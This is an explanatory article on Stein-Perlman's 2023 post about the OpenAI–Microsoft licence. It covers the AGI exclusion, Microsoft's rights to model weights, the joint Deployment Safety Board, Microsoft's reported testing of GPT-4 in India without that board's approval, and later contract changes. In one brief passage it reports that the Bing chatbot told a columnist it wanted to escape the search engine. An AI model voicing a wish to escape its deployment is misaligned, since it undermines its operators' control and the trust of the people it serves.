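# Zach Stein-Perlman on the OpenAI–Microsoft deal: the AGI exclusion, the board's authority and Microsoft's access to models

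## What did Stein-Perlman's post argue, and what was known about the deal?

*OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* is a short post about the licence that lets Microsoft use the models of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Zach Stein-Perlman published it on 3 October 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Stein-Perlman tentatively thought that OpenAI had to share its models with Microsoft until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". If so, Stein-Perlman argued, Microsoft's decisions could determine whether anyone released a dangerous system, however careful OpenAI was with its own products.

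In 2024, Stein-Perlman listed "AI strategy & governance" on the forum as a field of work and launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on their safety practices. By 2026, Stein-Perlman had moved to research on priorities for longtermist philanthropy, meaning donations aimed at the very long-run future.

### OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In March 2019 it added what it called a "capped-profit" company, which could raise money from investors. OpenAI said that investors and employees would get a capped return if it succeeded, and that everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit (Quartz). According to Fortune (2023), press reports put the cap for the first investors at about 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most about $1 billion.

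The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole arrangement through several companies, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes as they still existed in September 2025. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft held a minority economic interest, which gave it a claim on part of the profits but left control with the nonprofit.

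Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's later plan to restructure, quotes the testimony at length. Hedley and colleagues had a reason to stress the old safeguards, but they quote Altman directly. Altman said that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit side, that a majority of the nonprofit's directors were independent and held no equity, that binding legal commitments capped the profits, and that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

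Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. It added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's reporting on the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In announcing the first investment, OpenAI (2019) named Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. It said that building a product to cover its costs would have meant changing its focus, so it intended instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing them to market. The partnership therefore distinguished AGI from earlier technology from the start, although the 2019 announcement describes AGI differently, as a system able to master a field to the level of a world expert and to master more fields than any one person.

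The two companies disclosed little when they announced the third investment in January 2023. Microsoft (2023) called it "multiyear, multibillion dollar" without giving an exact sum, and wrote that the agreement let each company "independently commercialize" the resulting technology. OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would remain the exclusive provider for its research, its products and the interface it sells to developers, but gave no terms for the licence. GeekWire's headline referred to the deal's "new level of secrecy".

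OpenAI made the plainest public statement about the licence on its "Our structure" page, in text that Gizmodo dates to June 2023. OpenAI wrote that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", repeated its definition of AGI, and added that such a system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Those terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology", a phrase Fortune (2024) also quotes. The board had six members when Gizmodo wrote. OpenAI has since replaced the passage, and *Our structure* now describes the arrangement the company adopted in October 2025.

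### The argument

Stein-Perlman took the "Our structure" passage as a sign that OpenAI had to share its models and some other intellectual property with Microsoft until it reached AGI. Stein-Perlman hedges this premise more than any other in the post, calling the details "opaque, as far as I know" and conceding in a footnote that it is unclear whether OpenAI has to share everything short of AGI.

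The footnote matters because the passage states only what the licence excludes. Excluding AGI does not mean the licence covers every lesser model, and OpenAI's wording in 2019 had been "some" of its pre-AGI technologies. Microsoft's statement of January 2023 gives the premise a little support, since a company that can commercialise a technology independently must have some form of access to it. The two companies had not published enough for outsiders to tell whether that access extended to unreleased models or to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which let the holder run it and train it further).

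The second premise is that AI systems could cause a catastrophe with capabilities below the AGI threshold. Stein-Perlman offers no example, but the premise is easy to defend because OpenAI defines AGI by how much of the economy's work a system can do, not by how much harm it can do. A system might be useless at most jobs and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Altman later gave the premise some support. In a remark from early 2025 quoted by Hedley and colleagues, he expected serious, or potentially serious, short-term problems with "cybersecurity and bio stuff", while still placing AGI in the future.

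Stein-Perlman writes, in parentheses, "given that Microsoft is worse on safety than OpenAI", but gives no evidence. In support, a commenter called mic pointed to Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot against OpenAI's advice.

From these premises Stein-Perlman concluded that OpenAI's own care "mostly doesn't matter". Even if OpenAI did good alignment work (work meant to make a model behave as its developers intend) between training and deployment, and then deployed cautiously, Microsoft would still have its own model to release. The conclusion ends in a question mark and applies only "if OpenAI is leading near the end", meaning if OpenAI is ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive.

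The argument leaves unstated that Microsoft's decision settles the matter only if Microsoft receives the model in a form it can deploy by itself and is free to deploy it without OpenAI's consent. A right to sell access to a finished model that OpenAI had already made safe would be much less worrying than a right to take an unfinished model and adapt it.

Even if that step is granted, "mostly doesn't matter" is too strong. Suppose OpenAI would release an unsafe model with probability *p*, and Microsoft would release the same model with probability *q*. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If OpenAI cuts *p* to zero, the chance is still *q*, which is the core of Stein-Perlman's worry. But with *q* at 30%, cutting *p* from 30% to zero lowers the overall chance from 51% to 30%, which is a large gain. OpenAI's caution would lose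 most of its value only if Microsoft were very likely to release the model. In the comments, Stein-Perlman made a milder suggestion, that Microsoft's safety practices are as important as OpenAI's. The formula supports this version because it treats *p* and *q* alike, and this version doesn't require Microsoft to be less careful than OpenAI.

Stein-Perlman also considered a second way Microsoft might get dangerous systems. OpenAI depended on Azure for computing, which could make it hard to refuse Microsoft a model even where the contract allowed it to. Stein-Perlman thought this was mostly moot if the contract simply required sharing. But if the footnote's doubt about the contract is justified, the dependence still matters, because bargaining power matters most where an obligation is unclear.

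### The author's corrections

Stein-Perlman later added two notes to the post. In the first, Stein-Perlman withdrew the view that Microsoft had full real-time access to OpenAI's models. The reason was that Microsoft had built Bing Chat on a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI had already trained with human feedback by the time Bing Chat launched. Stein-Perlman also mentioned "some other reporting" without naming it.

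The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A company with live access to a better version would usually want to use it, so Microsoft's not using it is some evidence that it had no such access. But Microsoft might just as well have received the newer version too late to rebuild a product around it. The correction also concerns only timing. If Microsoft received each model some months late under the licence, it would still receive it before AGI, and the delay would help only if OpenAI used the time to find dangers and had some means of stopping the transfer. Stein-Perlman still complained about secrecy, writing that it was very unclear what access Microsoft did have, or why the companies were not open about it.

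In the second note, Stein-Perlman writes that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviews models before release. The note links to a Microsoft page dated 26 October 2023, so Stein-Perlman must have added it more than three weeks after publishing the post. If such a board could block a release by either company, the two decisions in the argument would become one, and Microsoft's level of caution would no longer be a separate risk. Stein-Perlman did not draw this conclusion and called the details opaque.

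### What the commenters disputed

Most of the comments that test the argument are about when Microsoft's rights would end. The tentative understanding in the thread was that OpenAI would pay most of its profits to Microsoft until it had repaid the investment, that Microsoft would then keep its capped-profit equity, and that Microsoft would receive OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI.

A commenter named Noosphere89 thought this amounted to keeping the property forever, and saw no reason to assume that building more powerful AI would ever satisfy the release condition. If that is right, the post understates the problem. Models could become more capable and more dangerous without outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and Microsoft would be entitled to all of them.

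According to OpenAI's page, the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had attained AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes the page more fully, and there the sentence on the board's power comes directly before the definition that Stein-Perlman copied into the footnote. Stein-Perlman quoted the definition and the exclusion but left that sentence out. The post does not discuss the board's power to declare AGI or mention OpenAI's Charter, the 2018 statement of principles by which OpenAI promised to pursue its mission. A declaration by the board could have cut Microsoft off from a new system, so the post omits a possible check on the danger it describes. That check would have been uncertain, because the directors would have had to apply a vague definition against the interests of OpenAI's largest backer, and press reports later described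 a second contractual test based on profits.

The writer gwern expected Microsoft's rights to run out much sooner, arguing that capped-profit equity is meant to disappear once the investor has received the maximum return. Even if intellectual property sharing came with the equity, it would extend to AGI only if OpenAI earned relatively little money before then, which gwern called plausible but not guaranteed. Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI's page explicitly excluded AGI from the sharing.

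That reply addresses only the part of gwern's point that concerns AGI. If the licence lapsed with the equity, Microsoft could lose access to dangerous systems well before anyone declared AGI, and the post's concern would be less serious. But OpenAI had published nothing that tied the licence to the equity, and Microsoft was far from reaching the cap. If the reported multiple of 100 applied to Microsoft's first $1 billion, Microsoft could collect $100 billion on that investment alone before the equity ended.

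Julian Bradshaw raised a different objection, to the post's question about why the relationship received so little attention. Bradshaw replied that the press had covered it widely and that LessWrong had discussed it for years, especially since Microsoft had begun to release one product after another based on OpenAI's technology. Stein-Perlman had seen that discussion but thought it didn't recognise that Microsoft's safety practices mattered as much as OpenAI's. When challenged to say who had ever claimed otherwise, Stein-Perlman could cite nothing specific, only the experience that people in AI safety paid far more attention to OpenAI because it was much better at making powerful models. The evidence for neglect is therefore one person's impression, though the explanation is plausible, since observers watch the company that builds the models and a licence can give the same models to a company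 they watch less.

In April 2024, Stein-Perlman sought more information from the companies by drawing up questions for several AI developers in connection with AI Lab Watch. The relationship between OpenAI and Microsoft had a separate heading. The questions for Microsoft were about how it measured a model's capabilities, which thresholds it used and how its reviews worked. Stein-Perlman received almost no replies from the developers and could not reach Microsoft.

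## What did Microsoft receive before AGI, and who decided whether to release it?

Stein-Perlman's claim that Microsoft's caution mattered as much as OpenAI's depends on whether Microsoft held the models' weights or could only use models that OpenAI ran, for example by selling their answers to customers. It also depends on whether Microsoft got the weights months before OpenAI finished its safety work or only afterward, and whether it needed OpenAI's consent before releasing anything. There is strong evidence that Microsoft had a broad legal right to use the models and that this right extended to the weights. The evidence of early access comes mainly from one model, GPT-4, and Microsoft and former OpenAI staff disagree about whether Microsoft waited for approval before testing that model on the public.

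### The legal right to use the models

Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, asked Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, about the first investment in the week the companies announced it. Brockman replied that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse to license a pre-AGI technology if doing so went against its mission. If this was true and stayed true, Stein-Perlman's main premise was wrong, because OpenAI could have withheld any model it thought too dangerous.

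Brockman was defending the deal against the charge that it betrayed OpenAI's founding ideals, so the contract would be better evidence. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short notice in The Verge, says that the agreement runs to 36 pages and quotes its definition of AGI, which matches the one OpenAI published. It quotes no clause on licensing or the delivery of models. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the case, reports that Microsoft's first investment secured "a commercial license to OpenAI's technology". That description doesn't show whether OpenAI could withhold a particular model.

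In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had built that year. The two companies were apparently still licensing models by name, which fits Brockman's account.

The later deals seem to have gone further. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial in May 2026 that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Nadella said that through the 2019, 2021 and 2023 deals Microsoft had obtained OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" licence to use the technology and sell products based on it. The licence excluded other companies, but OpenAI kept the right to commercialise its own work.

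A general licence to OpenAI's technology seems inconsistent with OpenAI being free to decide about each model. Nadella described the three deals together, so Brockman may have been right about the 2019 contract, and the later ones may have removed that freedom. Brockman may also have overstated that freedom from the start.

Even if OpenAI did keep a right to refuse, using it would have risked Microsoft's further investment. During negotiations over the second investment in February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had called a revenue target important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming; her notes from 2022 put the target at $100 million. GeekWire cautions that the documents are a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. They still show how much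 OpenAI wanted the next payment, which gave it good reason not to withhold its best model from Microsoft.

Nadella testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The distinction matters for Musk's claim that OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose. But it does little to answer Stein-Perlman, because Microsoft would not need to control OpenAI to release a model it already had the right to use.

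### Possession of the weights

The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* reproduces a text message that Altman sent Musk in October 2020. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," Altman wrote, adding that OpenAI kept the autonomy to release its own work. "A copy" most naturally means that Microsoft received the model itself, including its weights, and not just access through OpenAI's servers. Altman had no motive to exaggerate what Microsoft had received, because he was trying to reassure Musk, who had complained in public that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Altman mentions no restriction on what Microsoft could release.

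The clearest statement from 2023 about Microsoft's access to the later models comes from an outside analyst. After OpenAI's board fired Altman that November, *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, published in the business newsletter Stratechery, said that Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, "including source code and model weights". The article cites no contract for this claim. It concluded that Microsoft lacked only the people to use what it had, and that it would get many of them if OpenAI's staff followed Altman to Microsoft.

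OpenAI later supported the part about weights. When the two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, OpenAI said Microsoft "retains" its rights to property including model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models (training them further for a particular purpose). Microsoft could only retain rights it already had, so the licence must have covered weights before the revision. The wording doesn't show when Microsoft gained the right to weights, but together with the GPT-3 message and the Stratechery article, it makes it very likely that Microsoft had that right when Stein-Perlman wrote.

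Having a right to the weights did not necessarily mean that Microsoft had received every set. OpenAI trained its models on supercomputers that Microsoft had built, so the files were probably already in Microsoft's data centres, but a cloud provider isn't entitled to use a customer's files just because it stores them. Microsoft needed both the licence and an actual handover.

According to a footnote in the Stratechery article, the original agreement barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI on its own, but the author understood that the most recent agreement had dropped this restriction. Such a clause would have limited Microsoft's research but would not have stopped it from putting a dangerous pre-AGI model into a product.

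### Access before OpenAI had finished: the Bing chatbot

GPT-4 is the only model for which outsiders can compare the date Microsoft received it with the date OpenAI released it. A commenter on *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* quoted Microsoft's article *Building the New Bing*, which says OpenAI shared its next-generation GPT model with Microsoft "last Summer", meaning the summer of 2022. GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022. OpenAI then spent about six months fine-tuning it to give answers that human raters preferred, and released it in March 2023. Microsoft therefore had some version of GPT-4 at least six months before OpenAI offered it to the public.

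Microsoft also released GPT-4 before OpenAI did. It opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited set of users in February 2023 without naming the model behind it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 the following month, Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, confirmed that Bing had been using it. According to Peters in *The Bing AI bot has been secretly running GPT-4*, Mehdi told people who had tried the preview in the previous six weeks that they had already had an early look at the model.

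The commenters inferred that Microsoft had done its own fine-tuning, partly because it had the model before OpenAI finished its six months of work on it. Bing also tended to repeat itself, which reminded one commenter of a base model, a model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a well-behaved assistant. That commenter guessed that Microsoft had taken the August 2022 version and fine-tuned it separately. Another commenter had at first feared that Microsoft had deliberately undone OpenAI's safety training. This explanation made that suspicion unnecessary, because a base model has no such training to undo.

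The guess is plausible, and Mehdi's statement that Microsoft had "customized" GPT-4 for search gives it some support. But customising can also mean connecting a model to search results and giving it written instructions, without changing its weights. Odd behaviour also doesn't show how much safety training Microsoft did, because a model can behave badly after very little training or after a lot of poor training.

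If the guess is right, Microsoft had the powerful part of the model early but apparently lacked the later work that made it safer. That makes Stein-Perlman's first correction, that Microsoft probably lacked full real-time access, less reassuring than it sounds. In that case, Bing looks like a small example of the danger described in the post.

The harm was minor. Fortune (2023) recounts the best-known episode, in which the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. The two companies hurried to reassure the public.

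Evidence from after 2023 suggests that Microsoft saw more of OpenAI's work than the one model it was handed. Nadella testified that Microsoft had obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and that in future it could place one for every ten people OpenAI employed. At a company of 3,000 people, that would be 300. This does not show which projects those employees could see, though staff inside a laboratory would normally hear about a new model long before its release.

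Stein-Perlman had asked whether OpenAI had to share everything short of AGI. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement also says that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research included models "intended for internal deployment or research only", though it does not say how soon OpenAI had to hand them over.

### Whether Microsoft needed OpenAI's consent

Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft against building the early model into Bing because it might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Microsoft launched it anyway. One commenter on the post attributed this partly to resentment within Microsoft that OpenAI had upstaged it by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

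Microsoft did not treat OpenAI's advice as binding in this episode, but OpenAI may have had a veto over the launch and chosen not to use it against its largest investor. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the New York Times in 2024 that a predecessor of the companies' joint safety board had reviewed and approved the first release of technology based on GPT-4, in early 2023. If that predecessor was also a joint body, OpenAI took part in the decision to launch Bing, whatever its staff had advised.

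The two companies called the later body the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described it in a submission for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held that autumn. Microsoft and OpenAI had set capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", a phrase that would cover a Microsoft product built on an OpenAI model. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and applied them to several models, including GPT-4.

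The board could restrain Microsoft only if Microsoft waited for its decision. In a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that April over its approach to safety, said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. According to Kokotajlo, the board then learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

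Shaw denied it, saying that the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had been vaguer in February 2023, when a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, so the tests must have started on something else, but the statement doesn't rule out that Microsoft switched to a newer model while they were running.

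Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, but others support it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Altman had also told them in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The committee therefore did not approve everything automatically, but OpenAI's directors could not rely on what they heard about its decisions.

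A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 covered the same events, and the Indian news site Madhyamam summarised it in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. According to that summary, Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about the India test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, and Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the missing approval had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that Microsoft confirmed after the article appeared that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. That would contradict Shaw's denial, but Madhyamam quotes no statement and names no spokesperson, so its report of the confirmation is weak evidence.

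It is more likely than not that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the Indian public without the approval it was supposed to get. The accounts are not fully independent, since Hilton and Kokotajlo signed the same open letter criticising AI companies in 2024. But if McCauley heard about the test at the time, people inside OpenAI were calling it a breach well before Kokotajlo fell out with the company.

The consequences for the post's argument are mixed. A joint board existed and at least sometimes withheld approval, so Microsoft was not simply free to release whatever it received. But if the India accounts are right, the board depended on Microsoft to bring models to it, and Microsoft faced no penalty when it didn't.

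It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. Microsoft has since adopted its own review process, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes in a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The process checks whether a model could seriously help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, and whether it can complete expert-level tasks on its own, including AI research. If Microsoft rates a model as low or medium risk, it may deploy the model with suitable safeguards. A model it rates as high or critical risk first needs further review and stronger protections. If the joint board no longer operates alongside this process, Microsoft now uses its own thresholds to decide whether an OpenAI model is safe enough for its products, and OpenAI's judgement binds Microsoft only where the contract says it does.

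## Who could declare AGI, and what would Microsoft have lost?

Under the contract, OpenAI's judgement carried the most weight in deciding whether the company had built AGI. OpenAI's "Our structure" page assigned that decision to the nonprofit's board. In 2023 it therefore looked as though six directors could end Microsoft's access to new models with a vote, though according to later reporting, a vote alone would not have been enough.

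### The board's declaration and the profit test

WIRED reported in July 2025 that the board could declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft could contest the declaration only in court. But before OpenAI could withhold models from Microsoft, it also had to reach "sufficient AGI", a second test reportedly added in 2023. A system met this test if it could generate roughly $100 billion in profits. OpenAI needed Microsoft to accept that a system qualified, though Microsoft could not unreasonably dispute it.

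The profit test concerned what a system could earn, so OpenAI would have had to defend a forecast. Microsoft could reasonably have disputed almost any forecast by questioning the price customers would pay, the cost of computing or how soon rivals would catch up. OpenAI's position would have been especially awkward if it wanted to withhold a dangerous system, because it would have had to argue both that the system could earn $100 billion and that nobody should sell it.

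The news site The Information had given a different account in December 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Citing documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, it reported that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The profit figure defined AGI in this account, whereas WIRED described a separate test in addition to OpenAI's usual definition.

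WIRED's version is more likely. The 2019 contract already contained the usual definition, and "only when" means the profits were necessary for AGI but not sufficient. The difference would matter if a system made the required profits but still could not do most jobs. OpenAI could have withheld that system from Microsoft only if profits alone defined AGI.

Evidence from the Musk trial suggests where a figure near $100 billion may have come from. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. David Schizer, a tax-law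 expert who testified for Musk, said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their targets, so the reported $100 billion would cover only Microsoft and a few other early investors. The contract may have tied the profit test to these targets. If it did, the test would have become harder to meet each year, since four increases of 20% turn $92 billion into about $191 billion.

The profit test might have made little difference in the long run. Workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so a system that outperformed people at most paid work should be able to earn $100 billion. It could still fall short if it cost too much to run, or if competitors with similar systems drove prices down. The test would have mattered most just after a declaration, when the system had no sales record and OpenAI might have been most eager to keep it from Microsoft.

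Microsoft's access was therefore probably harder to cut off than OpenAI's public text of 2023 suggested. This inference rests on press accounts, not on the wording of the 2023 contract. If the accounts are right, OpenAI told the public about the board's decision but left out a condition that needed Microsoft's agreement.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. GeekWire writes that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models, and Futurism, summarising the Wall Street Journal, also refers to future products. Willison writes more broadly that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". The narrower account, limited to future models, fits OpenAI's public wording better, because the commercial terms applied to pre-AGI technology and a declaration would not have turned older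 models into AGI. Microsoft could probably have kept running its existing products, but on models that OpenAI and its rivals would soon have surpassed.

Accounts also differ on how long the licence lasted. Stratechery called it perpetual in 2023, while The Information reported in 2025 that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030. Both could be right if Microsoft was entitled to new technology until 2030 and could keep whatever it had received by then.

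In a report from the trial, Luciano-Adams writes that Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, said the updated 2023 partnership gave Microsoft access that now included AGI. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), covering the same testimony, says that Microsoft got no interest in post-AGI technology under the initial agreements and that the 2025 restructuring added it. The 2025 date is much more likely. OpenAI presented the post-AGI rights as new in October 2025, and Luciano-Adams's article seems to mix up the two deals. It says the companies praised their 2023 partnership for enriching the OpenAI Foundation, but the nonprofit took that name only with the restructuring. Molo may also have meant that under the profit test Microsoft would keep access to some systems that met the ordinary definition of AGI.

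It is also unclear how far the contract barred Microsoft from building AGI itself. Stratechery's understanding in 2023 was that the latest agreement had dropped the original ban on using OpenAI's technology to build AGI. But when OpenAI (2025) announced the October 2025 agreement, it said that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The word "now" implies that some restriction had lasted until then, which could have covered any pursuit of AGI or only work with OpenAI's technology. A declaration of AGI would have hurt Microsoft more under the broader ban, because Microsoft would have lost its supplier without having been free to develop a replacement.

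### The 2025 negotiations

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI provision when they negotiated it in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. By 2025, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believed his company was on the verge of being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recalls that Nadella had publicly dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. That standard had no force under the contract, but it suggests that Microsoft might have fought a declaration hard.

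WIRED reported in 2025 that OpenAI had drafted but not released a paper on "Five Levels" of AI capability. Such a scale could have weakened OpenAI's case for declaring AGI, because it treats general ability as a matter of degree, while the contract needed a point at which AGI began. Microsoft could have used OpenAI's own scale to argue that a model had not reached the upper levels. This possibility doesn't show that OpenAI held the paper back because of Microsoft.

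Microsoft's strongest bargaining position came from a different part of the contract, which gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court documents, shows that Microsoft got these rights with its first investment. Major Decisions needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that the rights covered the planned conversion, although Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board.

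In June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted to remove the AGI clause. OpenAI was also rumoured to be considering legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behaviour. OpenAI had less time to hold out because it needed money from a funding round, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, that depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year. The companies signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September and closed the final one on 28 October.

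OpenAI and Microsoft bargained over much else, including the size of Microsoft's stake and where OpenAI would buy computing power, so it is hard to say what OpenAI received for conceding on AGI. But the board's power to declare AGI was valuable to OpenAI as a commercial threat against Microsoft, as well as being a possible safeguard. OpenAI gave up most of that threat in a deal that secured its new corporate structure.

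### The October 2025 agreement

Under the new terms OpenAI announced, it would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. GeekWire slightly overstated the panel's role in its summary, which said the panel itself must make the declaration. If OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it, the panel would have nothing to verify. OpenAI did not name the experts or explain who would choose them.

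Microsoft would also have lost much less from a declaration. OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It did not explain what the guardrails were or who would judge if they were appropriate. Even after a verified declaration, Microsoft would therefore have kept access to OpenAI's most powerful products for up to seven years.

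Once AGI arrived, Microsoft would still have lost the exclusivity of its licence and Azure's position as the only cloud service through which developers could reach OpenAI's models. OpenAI would also have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. The share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from April 2026. OpenAI took in more than $20 billion in 2025, so if the share applied to all of it, verification would have saved OpenAI over $4 billion a year at that level of sales. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist, which may be why they gave the decision to outsiders.

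Microsoft's rights to research IP, which the agreement defines as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP includes unreleased models but excludes model weights, so it is unclear from the announcement which term applies to the weights of a model that OpenAI never releases. If the whole model counts as research IP, OpenAI could keep a post-AGI system from Microsoft by using it only internally. If the weights fall under the longer licence, which runs through 2032, Microsoft could claim them until then.

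Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, the agreement limited how much computing power it could use for a model. OpenAI described the limits as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would have constrained only a much larger project.

### The February statement and the April amendment

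In February 2026, on the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the new investments had not altered their agreement (OpenAI, 2026). They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". They did not give the definition, so the statement doesn't settle whether the profit test had survived the October agreement. By then the profit test could have affected Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and research rights, but not its licence to released models.

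The Daily Star, citing The Information, says that Amazon's large contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Declaring AGI could therefore bring OpenAI new money under Amazon's reported terms, whereas it would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under their contract.

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again. OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, but they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according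 to GeekWire.

OpenAI's announcement never mentions AGI, so the end of the AGI clause has to be inferred from the wording. Willison makes this inference with the caveat "as far as I can tell", and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the phrase about technology progress "an apparent reference" to the clause. Field (2026), in the Verge article *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, states more definitely that there is no longer an independent panel.

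The inference is strong for the main commercial terms. Under the October 2025 terms, AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its revenue share, but by April 2026 the exclusivity was gone and the payments had fixed limits. The inference is weaker for research IP and for the limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI, because the April announcement covers neither. The panel could in principle still have a role in those two areas.

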